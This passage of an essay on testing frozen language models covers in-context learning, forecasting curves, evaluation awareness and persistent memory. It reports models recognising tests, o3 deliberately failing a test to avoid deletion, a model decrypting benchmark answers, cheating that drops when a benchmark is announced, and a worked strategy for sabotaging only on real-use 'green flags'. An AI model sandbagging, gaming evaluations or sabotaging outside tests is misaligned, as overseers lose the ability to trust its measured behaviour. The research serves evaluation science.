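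Shen and colleagues' best evidence is that the order of the examples matters more when a model reads them in a prompt than when it trains on them. In the small case above, swapping the two pairs changes nothing (rounding aside), because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The team gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied far more than after real training on the same items by gradient descent, and more than after training by two common variants. The team also listed the words that became more probable when the model read the examples and those that became more probable when it trained on them. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two different orderings of the same prompt.

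Dherin and colleagues avoid this objection by making a weaker claim. Their theorem puts no restriction on the attention layer's output, so if reordering the examples changes A(C, x), ΔW changes to match. But the theorem gives no way to predict which order will produce which change.

Later work has mostly found that in-context learning only partly resembles training. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial languages to 18 open models, either through the context or through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of data. They wrote the grammars themselves so that the languages could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They then tested whether a model assigned higher probabilities to grammatical strings than to nearly grammatical ones. Fine-tuning usually taught the language better.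 The two methods led to similar probabilities across strings when a model had partly learned the language, but the probabilities diverged as it improved. Changing a language's symbols while keeping its grammar the same affected in-context learning but not fine-tuning. These differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that learning from examples in the context is just another form of training.

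Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, also treat a model's context and its parameters as different tools, which they call "fast" and "slow" weights. They note that changing the context alone typically cannot match the gains from changing the parameters. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, are more favourable to the analogy between the two. They studied prompts that show a model its earlier attempts and their scores, and proved that attention can weight the attempts by score as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm does. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions, but in several language models they found that attention followed the scores and that outputs shifted towards the high-scoring attempts.

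According to an older view, the model learns nothing new from the examples, which only help it recognise a task from its training. Dherin and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this view, in which random labels on the examples hardly reduced performance, and a later one that counts against it, in which larger models did learn from switched labels. The disagreement matters for testing. A tester could in principle list the model's tasks if examples only select among those it already knows, but the list has no obvious end if the model can learn new ones.

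This evidence makes it doubtful that large language models literally run gradient descent on the examples in their prompts. But someone predicting a model's behaviour may not need to know the mechanism if that behaviour follows a reliable curve as the number of examples grows.

### Curves that forecast adaptation

Several groups have fitted such curves. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, gave 12 versions of the Llama 2 language model up to 511 worked examples before each question. They modelled the score as a factor for the computing power spent on training, multiplied by a factor for the length n of the prompt:

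1 − exp(−B × (n / n₀)^β)

The fitted values of B, n₀ and β differ from task to task. The factor rises quickly with the first few examples and then levels off. If the prompt exceeds the length the model can handle, a further term lowers the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common-sense questions and 0.007 for translation. The team also applied the same curves to five models not used in the fit. Many of the errors were around 0.05 or less, but one small model scored 0.26 higher than predicted on common-sense questions.

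Some behaviour stays flat for many examples and then changes abruptly. This is harder to predict than a smooth curve with diminishing returns, but Bayesian models explain how a steady process can produce it. Suppose a model's behaviour depends on how likely it considers each of two readings of the task, and that the odds on the unusual reading start at 1 to 100 and double with each example. The probability of the unusual reading is 7 per cent after three examples, 56 per cent after seven and 91 per cent after ten. A tester who stopped after three would have seen almost no change, although the same rule applied throughout.

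In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a curve from this kind of reasoning and tested how well it extrapolates. They trained small language models on artificial data, fitted several types of curve to the first 5 per cent of points, and used each curve to forecast the rest. The Bayesian curve had a normalised error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the next best, a power law. When they fitted the curves to all the points, a logistic curve did slightly better than the Bayesian one. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons in a Bayesian way, but the Bayesian curve is still useful for forecasting.

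Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied a similar model to Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks that Llama rarely performs by default but masters within 128 examples. In their version, later examples count for less than earlier ones. They also pushed Llama towards or away from the behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activations, which shifted the turning point by a predictable amount. For strengths of the push left out of the fit, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities, so the result is better evidence about new strengths than about longer contexts.

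These curves are the best support so far for the physics side of the comparison. Once a user supplies examples, the model no longer answers as it did in the laboratory, but a forecast of how its answers will change with the number of examples may well be accurate. An in-context learning curve is the counterpart of the function θ(λ) that Lucas wanted economists to estimate, and it is much easier to measure because a tester can reset the model between runs.

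Each curve gives the average result for a given number of examples, so it can't show the effect of which examples are used or their order. The derivation by Arora and colleagues even treats all the examples as identical. The different orderings of news items that Shen and colleagues tested would all sit at the same point on the curve, at n = 8.

### Covering histories as well as questions

Someone testing a model with a fixed learning rule can vary both the question and the history, meaning everything that entered the context before the question. In the small regression case, the model outputs 0 for the question "x = 3" after no examples and 3.0 after two. A test report that lists questions and answers without histories would therefore be incomplete, even for a model with one attention layer.

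The examples affect that layer's prediction only through the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ, which was 2 + 8 = 10. The single pair (1, 10) gives the same sum, as does (2, 5), and after any of these histories the layer will give the same answer to every future question. A tester could therefore cover the possible values of one number instead of every history. With 20 inputs there would be 20 numbers to cover, however many examples the context held. Dherin and colleagues show that linear attention in general condenses the context into a table of fixed size in this way.

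Standard softmax attention does not condense its context this way. The odds in the Bayesian models might serve as an approximate summary, but only for behaviour that somebody has already thought to measure. Without a summary, the tester has to rely on counting.

Suppose users draw on a pool of just 100 possible examples and a context holds eight different ones. There are 100 × 99 × … × 93 ordered selections, or about 7.5 × 10¹⁵. Testing one question with every selection would take about 240 years at a million tests a second. Eight given examples can come in 40,320 orders, of which Shen and colleagues tried ten. If order made no difference, about 186 billion selections would remain, and testing them all would take a little over two days. With 20 examples in the context, the ordered count is about 10³⁹. Each example added to the context multiplies the number of ordered selections by almost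 100, while each question added to the test list adds only one test per selection. For k examples drawn from a pool of M, the count grows roughly as Mᵏ, as long as k is much smaller than M.

If a tester draws 3,000 histories at random and none produces a failure, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 histories drawn the same way would produce one. But users do not choose their examples at random from the tester's pool, and someone who wants the model to fail will look for the ones that cause failures.

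Clearing the context removes the history and everything the model learned from it. The model that receives the next question is then exactly the one the laboratory tested, provided that no stored notes carry over from the earlier session. This makes it possible to replay a history that led to trouble, stop one example earlier and try another continuation. Clearing the context also gives the operator some control over the number of possible histories, because the number of examples, k, can only grow until the next reset. An operator who clears the context after eight examples still has far too many histories to test, but fewer by a factor of about 10²³ than one who lets it run to 20.

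## A fixed model that behaves differently when it suspects a test

The histories in the last section differed only in their examples, but a context can also show who is asking and why. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an early case in which Claude 3 Opus remarked, unprompted, during an information retrieval task that an out-of-place statement was probably a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test.

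The weights stayed the same throughout, but the measurement left traces in the input, which is a problem for the physics view. A thermometer slightly warms or cools the water it measures, but a language model, unlike water, can respond to the purpose of the measurement. That purpose often shows in the wording of a prompt or in suspiciously convenient tools.

A system is reflexive if its behaviour changes in response to being predicted, measured or regulated. Lucas's firms were reflexive because they revised their expectations when policy changed. A frozen model cannot revise its weights, but it can still be reflexive if it learned during training to respond differently to contexts that look like tests.

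A model probably gets some of its knowledge of tests from the testers, who publish their methods, scenarios and theories about how models might deceive them. Developers then train later models on text from the web. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes that developers filter details of specific tests and oversight methods out of the training text of potentially dangerous models. Cam concedes that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. If the case is right, the fourth premise is true of each set of weights but not of a series of models, because a theory published about one model may shape the θ of its successor.

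### Telling tests from real use

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to say which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used tools to work through a task.

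Li and colleagues built a newer benchmark with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They chose the questions separately for each model, because a wording that works well on one model can do little better than chance on another. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each scored higher than their predecessors.

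These scores depend partly on the choice of transcripts. Every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble what any one company's users send. Li and colleagues regard direct questioning as an upper limit on what a model would notice unasked, but only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

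*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two clues that a model is being tested, an environment that looks fake and a task that only a tester would be likely to set. The team took logs of the institute's own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had a model summarise each job, and reran the jobs in a simulated environment. When models saw a real transcript and a simulated one side by side, most identified the simulation less than half the time. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. The team then used the same simulator for tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, and every model it questioned found these easier to identify as tests. In their written reasoning, the models often cited the high stakes.

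At least with the models of late 2025, a tester can make the setting realistic and still lead the model to suspect a test by asking about something dangerous.

Later reports suggest that models are getting better at recognizing tests. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card (safety document) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Tests and real use also appeared largely distinguishable in its internal representations. The same month, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. OpenAI also acknowledges that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt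 their answers* (2026).

### Acting on the suspicion

A model that recognised every test would not be a problem for its testers if it behaved the same way regardless. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its published principles for Claude. There is less evidence on whether models behave consistently than on whether they recognise tests.

Souly and colleagues counted how often models said, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 36.3 per cent with it. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 and 17.1 per cent, although it was slightly better than Sonnet at recognising tests when asked. A model that mentions tests less often is therefore not necessarily worse at recognising them. Models that mentioned a possible test often still did the task as if it were real. The team found no sabotage by any of the four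 models studied, but warned that they might miss a model that sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a small experiment from November 2026. Two Claude models were given a task that contained a tempting way to cheat, with and without an extra line at the start of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 per cent to 7 per cent, but reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The pseudonymous researcher peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work, and calls the result tentative. On a wider set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent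 for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, so its low score may partly reflect skill at spotting traps.

A model that recognises a test does not always behave better. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 model came across a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

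Anthropic tried to measure how often Claude Mythos 5.2 both recognises a test and acts on that recognition. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. But the blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic had described the effects on behaviour so far as "only modest".

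### Why a perfect score can be worthless

Suppose a coding model meets only two kinds of context, tests and real jobs, and can always tell them apart. Its behaviour is then a pair of entries, one for each kind. A model with the pair (safe code, safe code) and a model with the pair (safe code, sabotage) produce identical test results, because a test only ever reveals the first entry. If the tester began by thinking the two models equally likely, then after a perfect score

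P(saboteur) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

A million more tests would leave the figure at 0.5. The score does not depend on the second entry.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, conclude from cases like this that evaluators should consider that an advanced model may be acting strategically, and should use game theory to check their own reasoning. In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests, releases it only if it passes them all, and then uses it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would rather write code with security holes.

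The reassuring calculation assumes that a misaligned assistant sabotages 1 per cent of all jobs, whether or not they are tests. Such an assistant would pass 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent, so a clean record would make misalignment very unlikely. If the assistant can always recognise a test, a clean record is no evidence against misalignment, as in the two-entry case.

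Now suppose that it can never tell. The best it can do is to sabotage each job with some probability p, which should be high enough to do damage and low enough to get through the tests. If it gains nothing by writing safe code, it does best by maximising

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p

The first factor is the chance of passing, and the second is the expected number of sabotaged jobs after release. Their product is largest at p = 1/1,001. An assistant with this value of p passes about 37 per cent of the time and then sabotages about ten jobs. Realistic tests therefore catch many bad models and limit sabotage by those that pass.

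Real models fall somewhere in between, and the result depends on what they do when they are unsure. An assistant might recognise 80 per cent of tests and sabotage 1 per cent of all other tasks. Only 200 of the 1,000 tests could then expose it, and it would pass with probability 0.99^200, or 13 per cent, instead of 0.004 per cent. A larger set of tests would solve that problem. But an assistant could also behave well by default and sabotage only when it sees what Kovařík and colleagues call a green flag, something that could appear only in real use. If 5 per cent of the 10,000 real jobs contained one, the assistant would sabotage those 500 jobs and still pass every test, however many were added.

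A model can behave differently when it suspects a test without having desires or consciousness. Kovařík and colleagues point to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode, and to an experiment with digital organisms. The experimenters wanted to weed out organisms that copied themselves quickly, so they measured the copying rate in test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time. Selection produced this strategy without any reasoning, and training is also a process of selection.

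### What a frozen strategist cannot do

The organisms had many generations in which to adapt to the test, but a frozen model has none. Its f and θ were complete before the first test began, and they already determine how it responds to every possible context. The tester can look at each result before designing the next trial, while a model that starts each test with an empty memory can't use anything from earlier ones.

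Testers already exploit the fact that a model keeps no record of an attempt that has been rewound. Souly and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one model tests another. If the model under test becomes suspicious, the testing model can return the conversation to an earlier point and try a different approach. This risks selecting conversations in which the model is suspicious but doesn't show it. The team expects the effect to be minor with current models, because the testing model doesn't search very hard.

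Copying also lets a tester measure the effect of suspicion directly, as peralice did by changing one line. A laboratory could run thousands of variants, changing the supposed user, the files and the stakes, to learn which changes alter the model's behaviour. The results would show how the model responds to signs of a test, and they would hold for as long as anyone used those weights. A tester could then plot the effect of evaluation awareness in the same way as the effect of the number of examples in a prompt.

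Souly and colleagues add that suspicion matters less when it comes from the task. If users set the same tasks in the same proportions as the testers, the model should be equally suspicious in both settings, and the test will still represent real use. This helps with ordinary work but not with the power grid, where the worry is about a situation that has not yet come up outside a test. A real case might contain a green flag that none of the variants did.

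### Measuring and suppressing the sense of being tested

The third premise, that experimenters can read and alter every internal value, allows a more direct approach. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of short prompts, one of each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each prompt and averaged the differences:

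v = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator")

The vector v is a direction in the model's activation space. The further a new prompt's activations lie along v, the more the prompt resembles real use. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model is writing steers it towards reading the prompt as real use or as a test, much as Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama.

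In six open models, the direction separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. In the two models whose training stages are public, a weaker separation existed before any training as an assistant, which is consistent with models learning the distinction from ordinary text. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark contained no sign of test awareness, and the correlation between the internal signal and such signs never exceeded 0.19. A tester who reads only transcripts could therefore miss most of the models' internal test awareness.

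Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models. Steering towards the evaluator side made them talk about tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way did not consistently reduce this talk, because there was hardly any to begin with, and strong steering broke some models (one returned empty answers). The experiment measured only what models wrote about tests, but a safety tester needs to know how they behave once they no longer suspect one.

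According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful standing instructions when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested or monitored. The suppression had limited effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. In Claude Opus 4.7, whose system card appeared the same month, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Some of the good behaviour in these tests therefore seems to have depended on the models' sense of being tested. Alternatively, the suppressed representations may also have carried some general caution, in which case the altered model would behave worse than the one people use.

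A model might also notice the intervention. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes seven models trained to detect steering. The best detected up to 95.5 per cent of inserted concepts that it had not been trained on, with no false alarms. Detection did not help the models resist steering, and on one test of factual questions it left them easier to steer. The models needed special training to detect steering, so a frozen model without that training will not acquire the skill during an evaluation, but a later model might. Kovařík and colleagues similarly argue that training could gradually make all methods that look inside a model less informative, though they think such methods may be harder to deceive than standard benchmarks.

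Outside evaluators often cannot use these methods because they see only a model's inputs and outputs. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that they need access to the model's internals for deception tests to remain useful.

Suppressing a model's sense of being tested may still not expose one that misbehaves only when it has proof that the situation is real, because suppressing suspicion doesn't supply that proof. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) suggests making real use look more like a test, so that such a model would rarely be sure enough to misbehave. This could backfire, since Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave badly because it believes it is in a simulation where nothing has consequences.

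## A fixed model with a growing memory

Clearing a frozen model's context restores the model to its state at the start of testing. Many products now deliberately give up this property by adding persistent memory, which is text saved from one session and put into the context of later ones so that users don't have to explain themselves again. The weights stay the same, because memory acts only through in-context learning, but starting a new conversation no longer returns the system to the state that the laboratory tested.

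### How a note reaches a later conversation

Spark, a commercial memory service for AI agents, is a good example because *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) includes the prompts used with it. The paper's agent is a language model that handles bank customers' requests. When a conversation ends, the software indicates whether the model succeeded and prompts it to write one lesson in the form "when this situation arises, then take this action". The model adds a title and a question that a future agent might ask in the same situation. Automatic filters reject malicious or worthless notes and merge duplicates, and Spark stores the rest in a database.

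Later, another customer turns up with a similar problem. The model sends Spark a short description of the request. Spark ranks its notes by how relevant they are and how useful agents found them before, and returns the best matches as text. That text joins the context, and the model computes its next token from it as from any other text. If q is the model's query and R is the retrieval software, the context is now

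x = (instructions, conversation so far, R(m, q))

and the output is still y = f(θ, x, r). After the conversation, the update rule U turns the old memory m into a new one. The same customer can therefore get a different answer next month although θ has not changed, because m has grown, or because engineers have altered R or U.

Other systems follow the same steps but differ in how they choose what to write. The user may ask the assistant to remember something, the model may choose during a conversation, or a separate process may go through old conversations afterwards. Systems also differ in when notes are retrieved. Spark returns nothing until the model searches, whereas some products load part of the memory into every conversation.

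### What assistants and coding agents store

ChatGPT's memory has moved from the first of these arrangements towards the last. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the original version, from April 2024, as a list of notes that ChatGPT wrote mainly when a user told it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which reads past chats and writes its own synthesis of them. The version released in June 2026 relies on this process much more heavily. It also revises notes as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a note about a past trip. Because the memory can change while the user is away, the date must be one of U's inputs.

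According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, by late October 2026 ChatGPT could draw on past chats, saved memories, a user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It selects what is relevant to each response. Users can read and correct a summary of its memory, but the summary may leave out details, and the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Users can also open an unpersonalised temporary chat, which normally neither reads the memory nor adds to it.

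According to Syracuse University, Anthropic gave all Claude users persistent memory in March 2026. Claude saves information both on its own and when asked, and each project has a separate memory. When Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, runs in the cloud, it can also use what Claude learns in chats. Users can turn memory off for a single chat or task.

Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, has the most transparent of these memory systems. It writes notes about the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, current work and deadlines, and where to find outside information. It skips anything it could work out from the code. As of late November 2026, it stores these notes as ordinary text files on the user's machine, with an index. Every conversation starts with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is less, in the context, and Claude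 opens the other files when it needs them. The notes stay until the user or Claude edits or deletes them.

For an experimenter, the memory m is then a folder that anyone can copy. A ChatGPT user is closer to Ashby's second observer, who cannot see part of the machine and has to infer its state from the machine's past.

### Learning from feedback at a simulated bank

Tablan and colleagues asked whether a frozen model could improve from the kind of feedback a business already collects. They used the banking tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and has to leave the bank's database in the correct state. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. Leading models solve roughly a quarter of the tasks on a single attempt. Even with the necessary documents already in the context, the best solve only about 40 per cent.

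The team ran Mistral Large, a model with publicly available weights, on all 97 tasks in four rounds. One version of the agent searched the documents but kept nothing between rounds. This is retrieval-augmented generation, the usual way to give a model a company's knowledge. Another version also had a memory, which started empty, and learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. A final version received the correct sequence of actions after every failure.

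Over the four rounds, the agent without memory succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts, the one that learned from verdicts in 10.3 per cent, and the one that learned from corrections in 17.0 per cent. They started at similar levels, solving 6, 5 and 9 tasks in the first round. By the fourth round, the agent with verdicts solved 14 and the agent with corrections 23. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, succeeded in 24.8 per cent of attempts without memory and 39.7 per cent with corrections. With corrections, it solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the last.

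A test before release would have covered only the first round, when Mistral with corrections solved 9 of 97 tasks, less than half of what the same weights achieved three rounds later. The improvement was uneven, with 18 tasks solved in the second round and 16 in the third. When this agent solved a task, it solved it again in the next round 65 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 61 per cent for the agent with no memory. The agent that received only verdicts learned less but repeated its successes 88 per cent of the time.

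The timing of the gains was more regular, with scores improving when the same task returned. By the end of the first round the store held lessons from most of the tasks, yet first-round scores were about the same as without memory, so a lesson from one task evidently did little for the others. The memory may therefore have been just a list of answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent still has to recognise that a rule applies. They did not test whether the rules help with new kinds of task.

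They did test whether one model could use another's notes. They froze the two stores that had grown from corrections and let each model read the other's, without adding to it. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4 to 28.9 per cent with Sonnet's notes. This was better than it managed with its own, even in its final round. Sonnet's rate rose from 24.8 to 31.4 per cent with Mistral's notes, although Mistral is much the weaker model. On tasks that the reader had never solved alone but the writer had, the reader now succeeded about 31 per cent of the time in both directions. (In one direction there were only seven such tasks.)

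Replacing the model therefore does not remove what the system has learned. A new model may also start with an existing history. Anthropic lets people paste memories exported from another company's assistant into Claude, so Claude can begin its first conversation with them using notes that Anthropic had no part in producing.

The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. The authors work for the company that makes Spark, each condition ran only once, and the benchmark's verdicts and corrections were always right. Real customers' feedback can be late, missing or mistaken, and a memory would record lessons from mistaken feedback too.

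### Restoring the instructions but not the memory

Memory can also preserve behaviour that the operator has tried to undo. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides what can change in an agent into five layers: its initial training, later training that shapes its conduct, a written description of its character, its memory, and any weight changes during use. In a frozen model, only the description and the memory can still change. Reviewers can compare two versions of a description line by line and restore the old one. They can also read the memories, but that doesn't show how strongly each one will affect later decisions.

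Tallam expresses the difficulty of overseeing a layer as a score:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how fast the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily people can reverse a change, and o is how easily they can observe it, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With Tallam's values, the description scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.05 / 1.05 = 0.02 and the memory scores 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.65 / 0.60 = 0.61. Tallam chose these values for illustration, so the scores are an opinion about memory in numerical form rather than measurements.

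Tallam gave GPT-4.1 mini a description with instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, then replaced it with one calling for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then received five messages from a user who wanted speed and confidence, and decided whether to store them. Finally, Tallam restored the original description and left the memory in place. At each stage the agent answered five questions about awkward decisions at work, such as whether to release a barely tested software fix. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

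| Condition | Favours action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Edited trait | Fits current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

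The "edited trait" is the concise, decisive style that the new description asked for. It rose by 7.0 − 2.0 = 5.0 points after the edit. With the original description back in place it was still 5.4 − 2.0 = 3.4 points above its starting level, so the share of the shift that survived was

3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

Tallam calls this a hysteresis ratio, after the physical effect in which a system's state depends on its history. Iron, for example, can stay partly magnetised after a magnet is removed.

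With only five answers in each condition, the figure is fragile, and a one-point change in the score of a single restored answer moves the ratio by 0.04. The ratio also varies by trait. The same calculation gives 0.65 for favouring action and 0.94 for thoroughness. The judge came from the same model family as the agent and had access to the description in force, which may have biased its scores. Tallam describes the result as preliminary.

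A bigger problem is that the memories contained the user's explicit requests for quick answers with few caveats, including one message telling the agent to remember this preference. An agent that had kept its original description might have stored the same messages and become just as brisk. The experiment did not test this, so it cannot distinguish a lasting effect of the edit from ordinary compliance with the user's recorded wishes. In either case, an operator who expected restoring the description to bring back the old behaviour would have been wrong.

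Deleting the memory as well as restoring the description would remove every trace of the edit. The agent would be back in the table's first row, with the same weights, the same description and nothing stored. This complete reset is possible because the weights are frozen. The 0.68 is what remains after a partial reset, which restores the description but keeps the memory.

### Coding notes that weakened refusals

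The memories in Tallam's experiment were about the behaviour that changed. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a large change in a behaviour that the memories were not meant to affect. They used SE-Agent, a program in which a model reviews its own attempts at a task and draws strategies from them. They had Qwen3-Coder-480B work for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of ordinary repairs to real software. They then placed the resulting strategies in the model's context and asked it to write harmful programs.

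With the strategies, the model's refusal rate on these requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Someone who tested the model with an empty memory could have correctly reported that it almost always refuses to write malicious code, but that report would have been badly wrong after a few rounds of routine programming work.

The cause is less clear. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too much on past experience. Adding a sentence that told the model to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9 per cent and cut successful attacks to 13.1 per cent, which supports this explanation. But their main comparison is between a context with strategies and one without, so it does not separate the effect of the strategies' advice from the effect of putting any long text about coding before the request.

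The same researchers studied memories that lead an agent to take shortcuts. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions, the feedback on them, and a new request. In one, a medical agent had earned good ratings for reassurance, and it suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models took such shortcuts in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never did so without the memory.

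They also let one customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated users, testing it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. The Bayesian curves for in-context learning can also stay flat and then rise sharply, but they rise as similar examples accumulate, whereas this turning point depended on one customer. A tester who stopped at round 50 would have seen five good results. The experiment shows that such a collapse is possible, but a single run with ten questions per test can't establish how often it happens.

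*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, tested 11 newer models for shortcuts using 40 cases of the same kind. Ten gave more unsafe answers with memory. Their average rates across the four areas were 10 to 20 per cent without memory and 62.5 to 80 per cent with it. The other model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe answers in either condition. Adding a warning to the prompt had inconsistent effects. It cut GPT-5.2's rate in sales from 100 per cent to zero but left it at 100 per cent in customer service, and it made two other models worse in sales. Each area had only ten cases, so one answer changes an area's rate by 10 points. The study did not repeat the experiment on refusals.

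The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that a model's weights can make it resistant to misleading memories, or at least to these. Stored text can also make a system safer, depending on what the agent has read. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on a social network for AI agents and edit the files that described their own character. They then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tried to trick each model with 30 sets of hidden instructions on web pages. Fewer attacks succeeded with the edited file than with the original. The number fell from 16 to 10 for one model, but by only one for two others. Much of the popular material on the network was about security, which may explain the added caution.

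### Copying a memory and predicting one

After the collapse at round 60, Shao and colleagues could read the logs and find the refund that led to it. With a copy of the memory saved just after the refund, they could also delete the record of the refund and let the agent continue. An experimenter can delete one note at a time this way and measure what each contributes while keeping the weights constant. The second premise of the argument from frozen weights therefore holds for a model with a memory, if the experimenter has saved the memory too. Shao and colleagues recommend that operators log every change an agent makes to itself, keep copies of states known to be safe, and test that those states can be restored.

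Saving the conversations instead is not enough. If a tester replays the old messages to the agent, a near-tie between two words can produce a different answer. That answer leads to a different note, which changes later answers. Deterministic serving would prevent this, but only while the memory software stays the same, and OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's memory software more than once. In OpenAI's tests, factual recall was 67.9 per cent with the 2025 system and 82.8 per cent with the 2026 one, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The two systems would probably store different memories from the same chats.

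Deletion is also harder in practice than in an experiment with one text file. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory drawn from it, so a user has to remove the information from every chat, file and connected app where it appears. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Spark generates new notes by generalising from groups of old ones, so a mistaken lesson could remain after the note that introduced it is deleted. Erasing the whole store avoids this problem but also loses the useful notes.

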